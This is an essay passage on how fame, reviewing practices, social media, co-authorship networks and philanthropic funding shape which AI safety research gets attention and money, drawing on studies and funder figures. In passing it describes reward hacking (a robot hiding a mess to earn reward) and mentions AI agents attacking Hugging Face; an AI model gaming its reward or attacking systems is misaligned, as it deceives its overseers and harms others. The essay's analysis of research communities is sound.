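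A busy reviewer could reasonably treat Smith's record as some evidence about the paper. Rating a table higher because of who made it is harder to defend, since the reviewer can examine the table directly.

The experiment used only one paper, and about half of the reviewers who saw no name wanted to reject it. Names may matter less when a paper is obviously excellent or obviously flawed. The evidence that fame helps is stronger than the evidence that obscurity hurts. Reviewers who saw Inoua's name in the invitation and still agreed to review were milder than the others, and once Huber and colleagues took this into account, his disadvantage compared with anonymous review could have been due to chance.

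### Reviewers at a computer science conference

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, whose committees judge hundreds or thousands of papers at once. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) describe an experiment they ran at a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly split its reviewers into two equal groups. One group could see the authors' names and affiliations (single-blind review) and the other could not (double-blind review). Of the 500 papers, 453 got all four of their planned reviews, two from each group.

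Tomkins and colleagues then modelled the odds that a reviewer who could see the names would recommend accepting a paper:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{accept})}{\Pr(\text{not accept})} = e^{\,\theta_0+\theta_q q+\theta_1 v_1+\theta_2 v_2+\cdots}$$

Here *q* is the paper's quality as scored by reviewers who could not see the names. Each *v* is 1 if the paper has a certain feature, such as a famous author, and 0 if it does not. θ₀ sets the overall level, and each other θ measures how much its feature matters when quality is the same. For a famous author θ was 0.49, which multiplies the odds of a favourable review by e^0.49, or about 1.63. The multiplier was 1.58 for a top university and 2.10 for a top company (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook). If a paper would otherwise have a 25% chance of a favourable review, a famous author raises it to about 35%, and a top company to about 41%.

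"Famous" here meant only that a person had published at least three papers at earlier meetings of the same conference and at least 100 papers overall, and 57 people qualified. The confidence interval was also wide, from about 1.05 to 2.5. The larger multiplier for companies could matter for AI safety, where much of the research comes from laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI. A little-known employee of one of these laboratories may benefit from its name.

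Authors' names also affected which papers reviewers wanted to read. Reviewers at this conference first ask for the papers that interest them. Those who could see the names asked for about 20 papers each, compared with 25 for those who could not, and slightly favoured papers from top universities and companies.

This makes the results harder to interpret, as Tomkins and colleagues acknowledge. A reviewer who asks for a paper because they admire its author is likely to be kinder to it. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* shows that the experiment's statistical test can also find bias where there is none, when features of the papers are correlated in certain ways. For example, famous authors may write better papers on average. The quality score is a rough measure, since two reviewers who could not see the names agreed only weakly (a correlation of 0.38). The test could then attribute to fame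 what was really a difference in quality that the score had missed.

Other studies mostly find that names matter, though each has weaknesses. *The role of author identities in peer review* cites an observational study of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, which also found that reviewers favoured authors from top-ranked institutions. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* examined 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences and found fewer articles by newcomers where reviewers could see authors' names. This is only a correlation, because conferences that hide names may also differ in other ways.

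The most notorious experiment, by the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci, is also the hardest to interpret. Tomkins and colleagues recount that Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published papers to the same journals under the names of invented authors at obscure, invented institutions. Editors and reviewers recognized three as resubmissions. They rejected eight of the other nine, often for supposedly serious flaws in the methods. The invented names may explain the rejections, but so may chance. When a conference sent some of its submissions to two separate committees, the results implied that only 38 to 64% of accepted papers would be accepted again.

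Tomkins and colleagues advised the conference to consider hiding authors' names. Nine years later STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, decided to show them. Its rules for 2027 also require publicly posted submissions and a video in which an author explains the work. Each author may have at most five papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* argues that AI has made it easy to produce papers that their authors don't understand, and that authors should be willing to stand behind their work. Naming authors also makes it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest.

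Showing reviewers the authors' names may do little harm at STOC, since its papers are mostly mathematics and a proof is right or wrong whoever wrote it. Names would be more likely to sway reviewers at a conference on AI risk, because an argument about what a superintelligent system would do is much harder to check. But most of the public argument about extinction, including Hinton's interviews, Yudkowsky's book and LeCun's talks, never goes through anonymous review, and the audience knows whose argument it is.

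### More papers than anyone can read

The number of papers has also been growing faster than the number anyone can read. According to STOC, ICLR received 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. STOC usually received about 800, but its public list for 2027 has 1,665.

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, found that an unknown author has less chance of being noticed when a field publishes more papers. They examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, comparing years when a field published few papers with years when it published many.

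In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of all citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The share going to the less-cited half fell from 43.7% to just over 20%. The list of leading papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. Across all fields, the correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's rose from 0.25 at 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 at 100,000.

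Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Overloaded readers and reviewers understand a new paper by comparing it with well-known ones, so authors present their work as an extension of something famous. New ideas also compete for attention. In a small field, a good paper can gain readers gradually as people find it in other papers' references, but in a large one, more new papers arrive before this can happen. By their estimate, a successful paper in a field with 1,000 papers a year took a median of nine years to join the most-cited 0.1%. In a field with 100,000 papers a year, a paper usually joined them in less than a year or not at all.

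If this is right, papers in a crowded field need attention almost immediately, which favours authors who already have an audience. That advantage is an inference, however, because Chu and Evans studied famous papers rather than famous people. They also can't rule out other causes. Fields tend to grow as they mature, and mature fields may have fewer surprises left, although the effect of size remained when Chu and Evans adjusted for the passage of time. AI is one of the largest fields in their data, but deep learning took it over within a few years, so a large field can still change direction when the results are good enough.

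### Two accounts that recommend papers

Many AI researchers now rely on social media to learn what is new. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, looked for people on X (formerly Twitter) who regularly shared new machine learning papers with a large audience and did not mainly promote their own work. Only two qualified, an account called AK and the researcher Aran Komatsuzaki. AK had shared 9,171 papers and Komatsuzaki 1,273, usually within days after the papers appeared.

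Weissburg and colleagues paired each shared paper with one that neither account had shared. Both papers in a pair came from the same year and the same conference or journal, and had similar numbers of authors with similar citation records. From the papers that qualified, they used a language model to find the closest match in topic, based on titles and abstracts. Papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their partners. For Komatsuzaki the medians were 31 and 12. According to the abstract, the shared papers' medians were two to three times higher, but this is true only of Komatsuzaki's, since 24 is about 1.7 times 14.

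The obvious objection is that the two men have good taste. To check this, Weissburg and colleagues compared the scores that conference reviewers had given to the papers, and found no clear difference within pairs. They then used the scores to adjust their estimate:

$$\text{effect} = E[Y-N \mid \text{shared}] - E[Y-N \mid \text{not shared}]$$

*Y* is 1 if a paper is highly cited and 0 if not, *N* is 1 if reviewers scored it highly and 0 if not, and *E* is the average. A post on X can't change a review score, so if shared papers also do better on *N*, the difference must come from something else, such as quality, and the formula subtracts that difference. Before the adjustment, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely to be in the more-cited half and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth. The adjusted effects were smaller but still positive.

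This is a good design, but it probably doesn't remove the problem of taste. Review scores were available for only 939 of the 7,222 pairs. Reviewers also judge whether a paper is sound, while AK and Komatsuzaki may be choosing papers that other researchers will find useful, which is closer to what citations measure. Because Weissburg and colleagues matched papers by year, not month, one paper in a pair could also have had many more months to be cited.

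Randomised experiments avoid all this by choosing at random which papers to share, and they have found much smaller effects. In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (2024), Branch, Côté and colleagues tested their own posts. The eleven scientists had about 15,000 followers each on average. Every month, each of them randomly picked one of five new articles from one journal and posted about it. On the day of the post, people downloaded that article 3.9 times as often as the other four. After three years it had only 7 to 12% more citations, depending on the database, a difference that could have been due to chance. Two medical trials, *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* and *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles*, found no clear effect on citations either.

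These trials were in the life sciences and medicine, and the average post by Branch and colleagues led only 18 people to click on the link. AK and Komatsuzaki have far larger audiences in a field where researchers follow new papers daily. Their posts probably raise citations, but by less than the gap of 10 or 19 between the medians.

Both accounts have authority over what people read, though neither is run by a winner of the field's major prizes. They also pass on some of the authority of already prominent researchers. AK, for example, shared 85 papers by the robotics researcher Sergey Levine. Both accounts favoured papers from the United States, although American institutions often employ people who work elsewhere. Weissburg and colleagues studied machine learning as a whole, so their results do not show whether this sharing helps papers that warn about AI more or less than papers that reassure.

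### Who writes with whom

Researchers can also miss a paper because nobody they work with has mentioned it. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped who writes papers together in AI safety and AI ethics. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They scored each paper by the share of its safety and ethics keywords that were about safety, then combined the scores of each author's papers into a score for that author. The resulting network linked 4,564 authors who each had at least two of the papers.

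Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations were within one community, and describe these as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. The figure cannot measure this, because co-authors share a paper and no paper can be both purely safety and purely ethics. Someone with only pure safety papers can therefore never have written with someone with only pure ethics papers, and a count of such people alone would have come to 100%. Authors with mixed records make up 51% of the network, so the calculation must place at least some of them on one side or the other.

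Some of the separation in the figure also comes from how authors are scored. A paper written by two people counts towards both of their scores, which makes them more likely to end up in the same group. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among the authors, and found much less separation. But shuffling breaks the link between co-authors' scores, so the separation would have fallen even if the communities mixed freely. A stricter check would shuffle the topics of the papers and then recalculate the authors' labels.

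The divide is probably still real, since only 9.5% of the papers had keywords from both subjects. But about half of the authors had mixed records, so the papers are more specialised than the people who wrote them.

Roytburg and Miller also looked at bridge authors, whose papers connect groups that otherwise rarely work together. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. Roytburg and Miller concluded that exchange between the two communities depends on a small elite.

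When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, because most short routes through any network go through the people with the most connections, whatever groups the others belong to. Only about five percentage points are therefore related to the division between safety and ethics. They also redrew the links at random while keeping each author's number of links the same, and the figure fell to 38.3%. The real network does rely more on its central people than a random one would, but this is mostly true of the field as a whole, not of the border between safety and ethics.

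Roytburg and Miller then removed the best-connected authors to see whether the network would fall apart. After 100 removals, the top 1%'s share of the paths was zero. It was also zero in both random comparisons, which suggests that the removals had used up the people the measure counts. The top 5% still had 81.8%, down from 88.1%. In the network with redrawn links, the top 5%'s share fell much faster, from 77.0% to 44.2%, which is the reverse of Roytburg and Miller's claim that the real network loses its connections more quickly. The share of collaborations inside one community did rise somewhat, from 83.1% to 85.8%. The first version of the abstract said that removing even a few authors or papers "dramatically increases network segregation", but Roytburg and Miller left this out when they published the paper in July 2026.

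Even a complete map of co-authors would not show who reads whom, because researchers also read and cite people they have never worked with, and may follow a rival community closely in order to criticise it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the subjects of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers using their titles and abstracts. The two communities' main subjects differed much as one would expect, but both worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. These shared concerns give each side some reason to read the other, though a safety researcher could still work on transparency for years without noticing earlier work on it by ethics researchers.

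### Two hundred chosen papers

The smaller study *What holds AI safety together?* (2026) mapped AI safety alone, using 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 that a group of doctoral students in social science chose by hand. More than 95% of the papers' 1,815 authors belonged to a single connected network. Authors who gave different affiliations on different papers made up less than a tenth of the total, but over 60% of those who most often lay on the shortest paths between other authors. Universities were at the centre, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote more papers than any other institution but mostly worked without outside collaborators.

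Much of this could result from how the students chose the papers. They wanted to represent what people in the field regard as its canon, so they began with landmark papers and then searched for the work of prominent researchers. They checked their choices against four reading lists, including a Harvard syllabus and a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. This method was likely to put prominent people at the centre of the collection, and an unknown researcher's critique could get in only if someone prominent had already noticed it.

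The students posted the work online and asked for criticism. One reader pointed out that MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, had contributed to about 185 papers, almost as many as the 200 in the whole collection. Its mentors come from other institutions, which might explain why universities looked so central. Another reader noted that about 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alone, which is one of the 200. The students replied that "every purposive sample is opinionated" and planned to compare their results with a larger collection.

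The network is therefore an unreliable map of the field. The reading lists behind it may be more informative, since newcomers learn from them what they are expected to know. Someone who teaches from Hendrycks's textbook lets him choose some of their students' reading, and citation counts would not measure that influence.

### How dissenting papers fare

Peer reviewers do not seem to punish new ideas in general. *Is novel research worth doing?* looked at submissions to 49 journals and found that reviewers' recommendations had little to do with how novel a paper was. Novel papers received slightly more citations in their first year. But these findings may not extend to dissent, because a new technique can be novel without contradicting what readers already believe.

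Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe three responses to dissent on AI risk: some people try to discredit the other side, some refuse to discuss the disagreement, and some attend the same conference as their opponents but talk past them. They recommend a fourth, in which both sides state exactly where they disagree and work together where they can. They did not count how often each response occurs. Three well-known critiques from different parts of the debate give some idea of the range.

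*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) is the paper on language models that led to Gebru's departure from Google. Google's objections did not stop people from reading it, and the publicity probably brought it more readers. Roytburg and Miller cite it for the argument that worrying about distant catastrophes takes attention away from present harms, although that was not its main subject. Chu and Evans write that famous papers can serve as "intellectual badges", which authors cite to show readers how to place their work, and something similar seems to have happened here. A paper can be well known in this sense while few of the people citing it engage with its argument.

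Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) was an essay published by an institute at Columbia University, so a study of conference papers like Roytburg and Miller's would miss it. People certainly read it, but not always carefully, since Narayanan and Kapoor soon had to write a guide to what they had meant. A clear change of position followed in 2026, but it was their own and came after that summer's incidents with AI agents. The researchers they disagreed with had not shut them out. Bengio led the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which lists both Kapoor and Narayanan as contributors, along with Hinton.

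Safety researchers have criticised their own field too. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Hendrycks and colleagues asked whether researchers' safety tests really measure progress on safety. Roytburg and Miller, who want safety and ethics researchers to develop shared tests, cite it as a criticism of how the field uses such tests. So the critique reached people outside the community it was aimed at. One of its authors had also written a textbook that others in the field were already using, an advantage most critiques lack.

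These critics all had some standing. Gebru had co-led a team at Google, Narayanan and Kapoor were well known for exposing exaggerated claims about AI, and Hendrycks runs one of the best-known safety organisations. Their cases show that dissent from people with such standing gets attention, on either side of the argument. The cases are not evidence of what happens to a sound objection from someone without it, because an objection that nobody reads leaves very little to study.

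Citations are also an unreliable measure of how dissent is received, because researchers cite papers to attack them as well as to agree with them. A famous paper that most researchers reject can collect more citations than a sound one that changes a few minds. None of the studies described here compares how readers treat dissenting and conventional papers of equal quality on AI risk.

Researchers could use existing methods to study how dissent and author prominence affect a paper's reception. They could adapt Weissburg and colleagues' approach by pairing each dissenting paper with a conventional one that has similar review scores, a similar topic and equally prominent authors, then counting serious replies as well as citations. Because what counts as dissent depends on the community, they would have to do this separately for sceptics writing for safety researchers and for alarmed authors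 writing for sceptics. They could also repeat the Smith and Inoua experiment with an argument about extinction instead of a finance paper. Reviewers in each community would receive the same text under Hinton's name, LeCun's name, an unknown name or no name. Hinton and LeCun would both have to agree to put their names to the argument, so it would have to be narrow enough for both to accept.

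## How leading figures steer research agendas and funding

People are free to ignore a famous researcher's paper, but researchers need salaries, supervisors and computing time, and the people who provide these have opinions about which problems matter. In AI safety, a leading figure's judgement often influences other people's work in stages. He or she publishes a list of open problems, and a funder offers money for work on them. Training programmes pair beginners with mentors who study the same problems, and laboratories and non-profits hire the graduates.

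The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In February 2025 it listed 21 technical research areas on which it planned to spend about $40 million within months.

Coefficient Giving's staff now also choose projects before anyone applies. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one of its grantmakers explained in May 2026 that staff identify a gap in the field, recruit a founder to fill it and help the new project grow quickly. One such gap was the lack of a credible scorecard for AI companies. The team had closed an open call for proposals to make time for this work. Each new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient's call for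 founders, similarly offers them "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns".

Few people outside the field could name one of these grantmakers, so their authority comes from their positions rather than fame. It is also more direct than the authority most of the eminent medical researchers had.

The funder has also produced some of the beliefs that guide its spending. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes a team at the funder that investigated the assumptions behind its priorities. He sums up those assumptions as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". The team's work included a report on timelines by Ajeya Cotra, one of the people Clarke's respondents most often deferred to. An applicant who shares Coefficient's view of timelines may therefore have got it from Coefficient.

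### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Six researchers published this list of problems in June 2016. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were at Google, John Schulman was at OpenAI, and Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt were doctoral students. Most of their colleagues knew worries about uncontrollable AI from philosophy or science fiction, if at all. The six restated some of these worries as five problems that a machine learning researcher could run experiments on, and illustrated them with a cleaning robot:

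- It should not knock over a vase because that is the quickest route (side effects).
- It should not cover up a mess to be rewarded for a clean room (reward hacking).
- It should learn what people want even if they can only check its work occasionally (scalable oversight).
- It should not find out what happens when a wet mop touches an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- It should notice that habits learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

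The 5,000 or so papers that cite the list might have been written without it. Researchers had already studied all five problems. Statisticians had worried for decades about data that change after a model is fitted, and by 2015 there was enough work on safe exploration for a long survey. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, had already given about $7 million to 37 research projects in 2015, using a donation from Elon Musk. As AI systems became more capable, their failures would have attracted researchers anyway.

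The best evidence that the list had some effect is the later work of Christiano and Amodei, who helped write it. In 2017 they and their colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without writing down what a backflip is. They showed a person about 900 pairs of short clips of the robot moving and asked which clip in each pair looked more like a backflip. A neural network learned to predict the answers, and the robot learned to do whatever this network scored highly. Developers later used the same basic method to make ChatGPT and other chatbots follow instructions. But Christiano had been writing about learning from human judgements before 2016, so the list partly recorded a plan he already had.

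The topics on the list also grew unevenly. Learning from human feedback became a huge subject once companies needed it for their products, while avoiding side effects remained a specialist topic, so a place on the list was not enough to make a topic take off. The list probably gave researchers a shared vocabulary and made the field respectable sooner, and commercial demand then had more influence on which parts of it grew.

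None of the six was eminent in 2016, although the names of Google and OpenAI must have helped. Amodei now runs Anthropic, which he founded with Olah and five others. He and Christiano became technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Setting an agenda seems to have given these researchers much of their current standing, so a study that looked only at famous people and the growth of their topics could easily reverse cause and effect.

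### Mechanistic interpretability

Olah is the person most closely associated with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out, piece by piece, how a neural network produces its answers. At Google, he and his colleagues made pictures of what individual artificial neurons respond to. At OpenAI in 2020, they described "circuits", such as one in which detectors for windows and wheels combine into a detector for cars. He then took the programme to Anthropic and applied it to language models. In 2024, Anthropic estimated that about 50 people in the world worked full-time on mechanistic interpretability, many of them its own staff.

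Neel Nanda, who had worked with Olah at Anthropic, did much to open the agenda to beginners. In December 2022 he began publishing *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, sorted by difficulty. He also wrote tutorials and a software library, took on trainees through the MATS programme, and went on to lead the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. A student could start with a problem from his list, continue under his supervision and apply for a job on his team. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, though the programme covers many subjects besides interpretability.

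Much of the growth came from a tool called the sparse autoencoder. A network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It takes the network's activity *x* at some point and rebuilds it from a large dictionary of directions *d*ᵢ, each switched on by an amount *f*ᵢ. In training, it minimises

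$$\Big\lVert x-\sum_i f_i\,d_i\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

The left-hand term is the error in the reconstructed activity. The right-hand term, scaled by λ, is a penalty for switching on many directions at once. Ideally, each direction stands for one recognisable concept. In October 2023 Anthropic used the method to split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 such features, and many groups adopted it.

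Other researchers already had the idea. An independent group had posted similar results a few weeks earlier, and a 2021 paper had applied the same kind of dictionary to language models, with LeCun as one of its four authors. LeCun was much more famous than Olah, but his paper did not start a comparable boom. This suggests that a researcher's fame alone does little to spread an agenda. Olah's agenda also had the support of a laboratory, funders and a supply of trainees.

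Researchers had also been looking inside language models for years. A 2020 review covered more than 150 studies of a single model, Google's BERT. Some language-processing researchers complained to the publication Transformer that newcomers ignored this work and so tended to "reinvent" its methods. Dan Hendrycks called the surge in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". Hendrycks has his own research agenda to promote, but he is right that the field has a connection to Anthropic's leaders, since Olah is one of them. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who work on language processing, gave more ordinary reasons for the surge in 2024, among them that "Students need advisors" and "Funders need grant recipients".

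Nanda's team then changed direction. In March 2025 it reported that sparse autoencoders had done poorly at the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe, which just takes a weighted sum of the network's activity, did better. In December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team gave up near-complete reverse engineering as the main goal. It proposed choosing problems that matter for the safety of real models, trying the simplest method first, and judging progress by performance on measurable tasks.

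About three years after publishing his list of problems, Nanda publicly abandoned much of the agenda he had promoted. He gave it up easily, which suggests the view was not entrenched. He was not the first to find the problem, since a benchmark from Stanford University had already shown in January 2025 that simple methods beat sparse autoencoders. But as a leading figure, he may have made it easier for others to admit what the results already implied.

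Not everyone followed Nanda. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, published a defence of the more ambitious goal within days. Amodei had written that April that interpretability should be able to detect most problems in a model by 2027. When leaders disagree, a newcomer's choice of mentor may matter more than any consensus. Comparing the number of new papers on sparse autoencoders before and after December 2025, inside and outside Nanda's circle, would help separate the effect of his announcement from the effect of the poor results.

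### Who pays for AI safety research

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from the summer of 2026, lists the main philanthropic funders. Many of its figures are estimates, and some money may appear twice because funders give to each other.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
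| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Six smaller funders | $29 million | at least $50 million |

Coefficient gave about 72% of the 2025 total. Economists often summarise concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares:

$$H=\sum_i s_i^2$$

Dividing 1 by *H* gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated. For 2025 it is about 1.8, even though eight funders in the list gave money. For 2026 the expected figures give about 2.6, with Coefficient's share falling to 56%. The field would still depend on the decisions of very few funders, but somewhat less than in 2025.

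The list leaves out governments and most of the work inside laboratories. Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023 with an initial £100 million. The US National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme on safe learning systems the same year, and Open Philanthropy paid for part of it. The laboratories may well spend more on safety than all the philanthropists, but they don't publish comparable figures.

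One episode suggests that eminent staff can win a public commitment to such spending but lack the power to enforce it. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new team that would work out how to control superintelligence, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both men left in May 2024, OpenAI broke up the team, and press reports said that the team had never received the promised share.

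These sums may soon look small. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund. By comparison, Coefficient has directed a little over $8 billion to all its causes since 2014. Olson (2026) expected in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create the largest charitable organisations in the world.

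The founders haven't said how much of their pledge will go to AI safety, and Pollard mentions global health, animal welfare and a savings scheme for American children as other possible beneficiaries. But one per cent of the pledge would be more than Coefficient expects to spend on AI in 2026. The pledge averages $16 billion per founder, and one of the seven is Olah, whom KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* identifies as the company's head of interpretability research. Olah did more than anyone else to define that field's research agenda, and may soon be able to pay for all the work on it several times over.

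More donors could make the field less dependent on Coefficient. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in a July discussion that he didn't expect it to be "overwhelmingly dominant". But many of the new donors will have made their money at the same company, and may agree with each other about what matters.

They will also be paying for scrutiny of the industry that made them rich. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood Research, a non-profit that OpenAI asked to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Stan also reported Berger's projection that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, provided both companies went public, and argued that independent scrutiny was coming to depend on the valuations of the companies being examined. Chen (2026), in *Open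 questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, were already heavily exposed to AI companies. Both were early investors in Anthropic, though Moskovitz and Tuna have moved their stake into a non-profit.

This could affect which proposals people dare to make, even if the funder is honest. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, warned in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* that many safety advocates might be "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt the companies badly. A researcher who thinks Anthropic should stop training new models may wonder whether its founders would fund work arguing for that.

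### What one early grant does

Funders tend to favour people who have already won funding, which can turn small early differences into large ones. Measuring this effect requires separating what a grant does from the talent that helped someone win it. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) separated the two using records from the main Dutch programme for young scientists. Committees ranked recent PhDs, and everyone above a fixed line received an early-career grant of €250,000. Applicants just above and just below the line had nearly the same scores, so which side they landed on was more or less luck.

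| What happened later | Just missed the grant | Just won it |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Four years after the competition, the narrow winners had received about €40,000 more in further research money than the narrow losers. After eight years the gap was about €180,000, and the winners had received more than twice as much as the losers, not counting the original grant. Applicants ranked next to each other on the same side of the cutoff showed no such gap, so a hidden difference in ability is unlikely to explain it.

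The early grant did not seem to make people better scientists, as winners just above the funding line had no more publications or citations than applicants just below it. Bol and colleagues suggest that later committees were impressed by the grant itself, although winners may also have had more time to write good proposals. A British study, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, likewise found that early grants raised later research income but, in the sample as a whole, improved no other academic outcome.

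Some of the gap arose because the narrow losers applied for the mid-career grant less often than the narrow winners. Among those who did apply, about 25% of the losers won it, against 44% of the winners. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% of them would have won instead of 10%. Discouragement therefore accounts for roughly a third of the gap, or about half if the extra applicants had succeeded as often as the winners did.

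The Dutch effect may be unusually large. When other researchers repeated the analysis on 14 programmes in Europe and North America, 20% of narrow winners later won another grant, compared with 18% of narrow losers, a difference that could be due to chance. Funded applicants applied again more often, but the researchers found no reliable sign that reviewers scored them more highly.

In AI safety, a place on a training programme may work like the Dutch grant. Transformer reports that MATS is nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, so it must turn away many people who are almost as good as those it accepts. Accepted applicants gain a mentor, a paper and an introduction to funders, while rejected ones may move to other work. If the mentors mostly share an outlook, the people who stay will tend to share it too, even if no one is rejected for their opinions. If MATS has kept applicants' scores,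 it could test this by tracking those who narrowly got in and those who narrowly missed.

### Money for opposed views

Wealthy backers have also paid for the convictions of three famous researchers who disagree about the danger and what to do about it.

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. He wants to build what he calls a Scientist AI, meant to explain and predict the world without having goals of its own. It could act as a safeguard on less trustworthy agents by estimating the probability that an agent's next action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high.

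Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. The company says safe superintelligence is its only goal and will be its first product, so it has nothing to sell in the meantime. Investors gave it $1 billion within three months and another $2 billion in the spring of 2025, when they valued it at $32 billion.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025, and by March 2026 his company AMI Labs had raised about $1 billion. He believes language models will never reach human-level intelligence, and is building "world models". These learn how the physical world behaves from video and other sensor data, so that a machine can predict the results of its actions and plan. He also expects such systems to be easier to control, because their designers can build in the objectives and limits that govern every plan.

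These companies had no revenue and little to demonstrate when they raised the money, so investors were mostly betting on the founders. An unknown researcher with the same plan would hardly have raised a billion dollars. But the sums don't measure how convincing each founder is about risk, because an investor in Safe Superintelligence may not care whether superintelligence is dangerous as long as Sutskever can build it. Investors also hope for a return, while LawZero's donors don't, which probably explains most of the hundredfold difference between what Sutskever and Bengio raised.

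Competition between backers makes it harder for any one view to become entrenched among people who are already eminent, but it doesn't help unknown critics.

### How the safety community passes on its ideas

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of how the AI safety community creates and spreads knowledge. They traced the community's ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to people who will live in the far future.

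Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI. The student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and follows debates on the community's web forums. Career advisers present AI risk as one of the best uses of a talented person's life, so the student takes a job at an AI company and reads safety papers from the same forums in the evenings. Forecasts make the danger feel close by putting dates and probabilities on it. Prize competitions pay outsiders to work on questions that the community has chosen. They argue that these activities reinforce each other. The abstract for a talk on the research, announced by Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, adds that members spread out into companies, universities and policy organisations, which "ensures their continued input into global discourse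 about AI".

This is convincing as a description, and it fits other accounts. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to make elite institutions take existential risk seriously, which supplied people to laboratories, universities, think tanks and the US government. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites the study as evidence of a possible monoculture that relies heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes that researchers publish enough of their work for outsiders to check it.

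But the study can't show that the community is unusually closed, because Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other communities in the same depth. Economists and physicists also have textbooks, career advice and prizes that pass on their founders' assumptions. AI ethics researchers have their own conferences and funders, and the map of co-authors suggests that they mostly write with each other too. We also can't judge whether an idea is true from the way it spreads.

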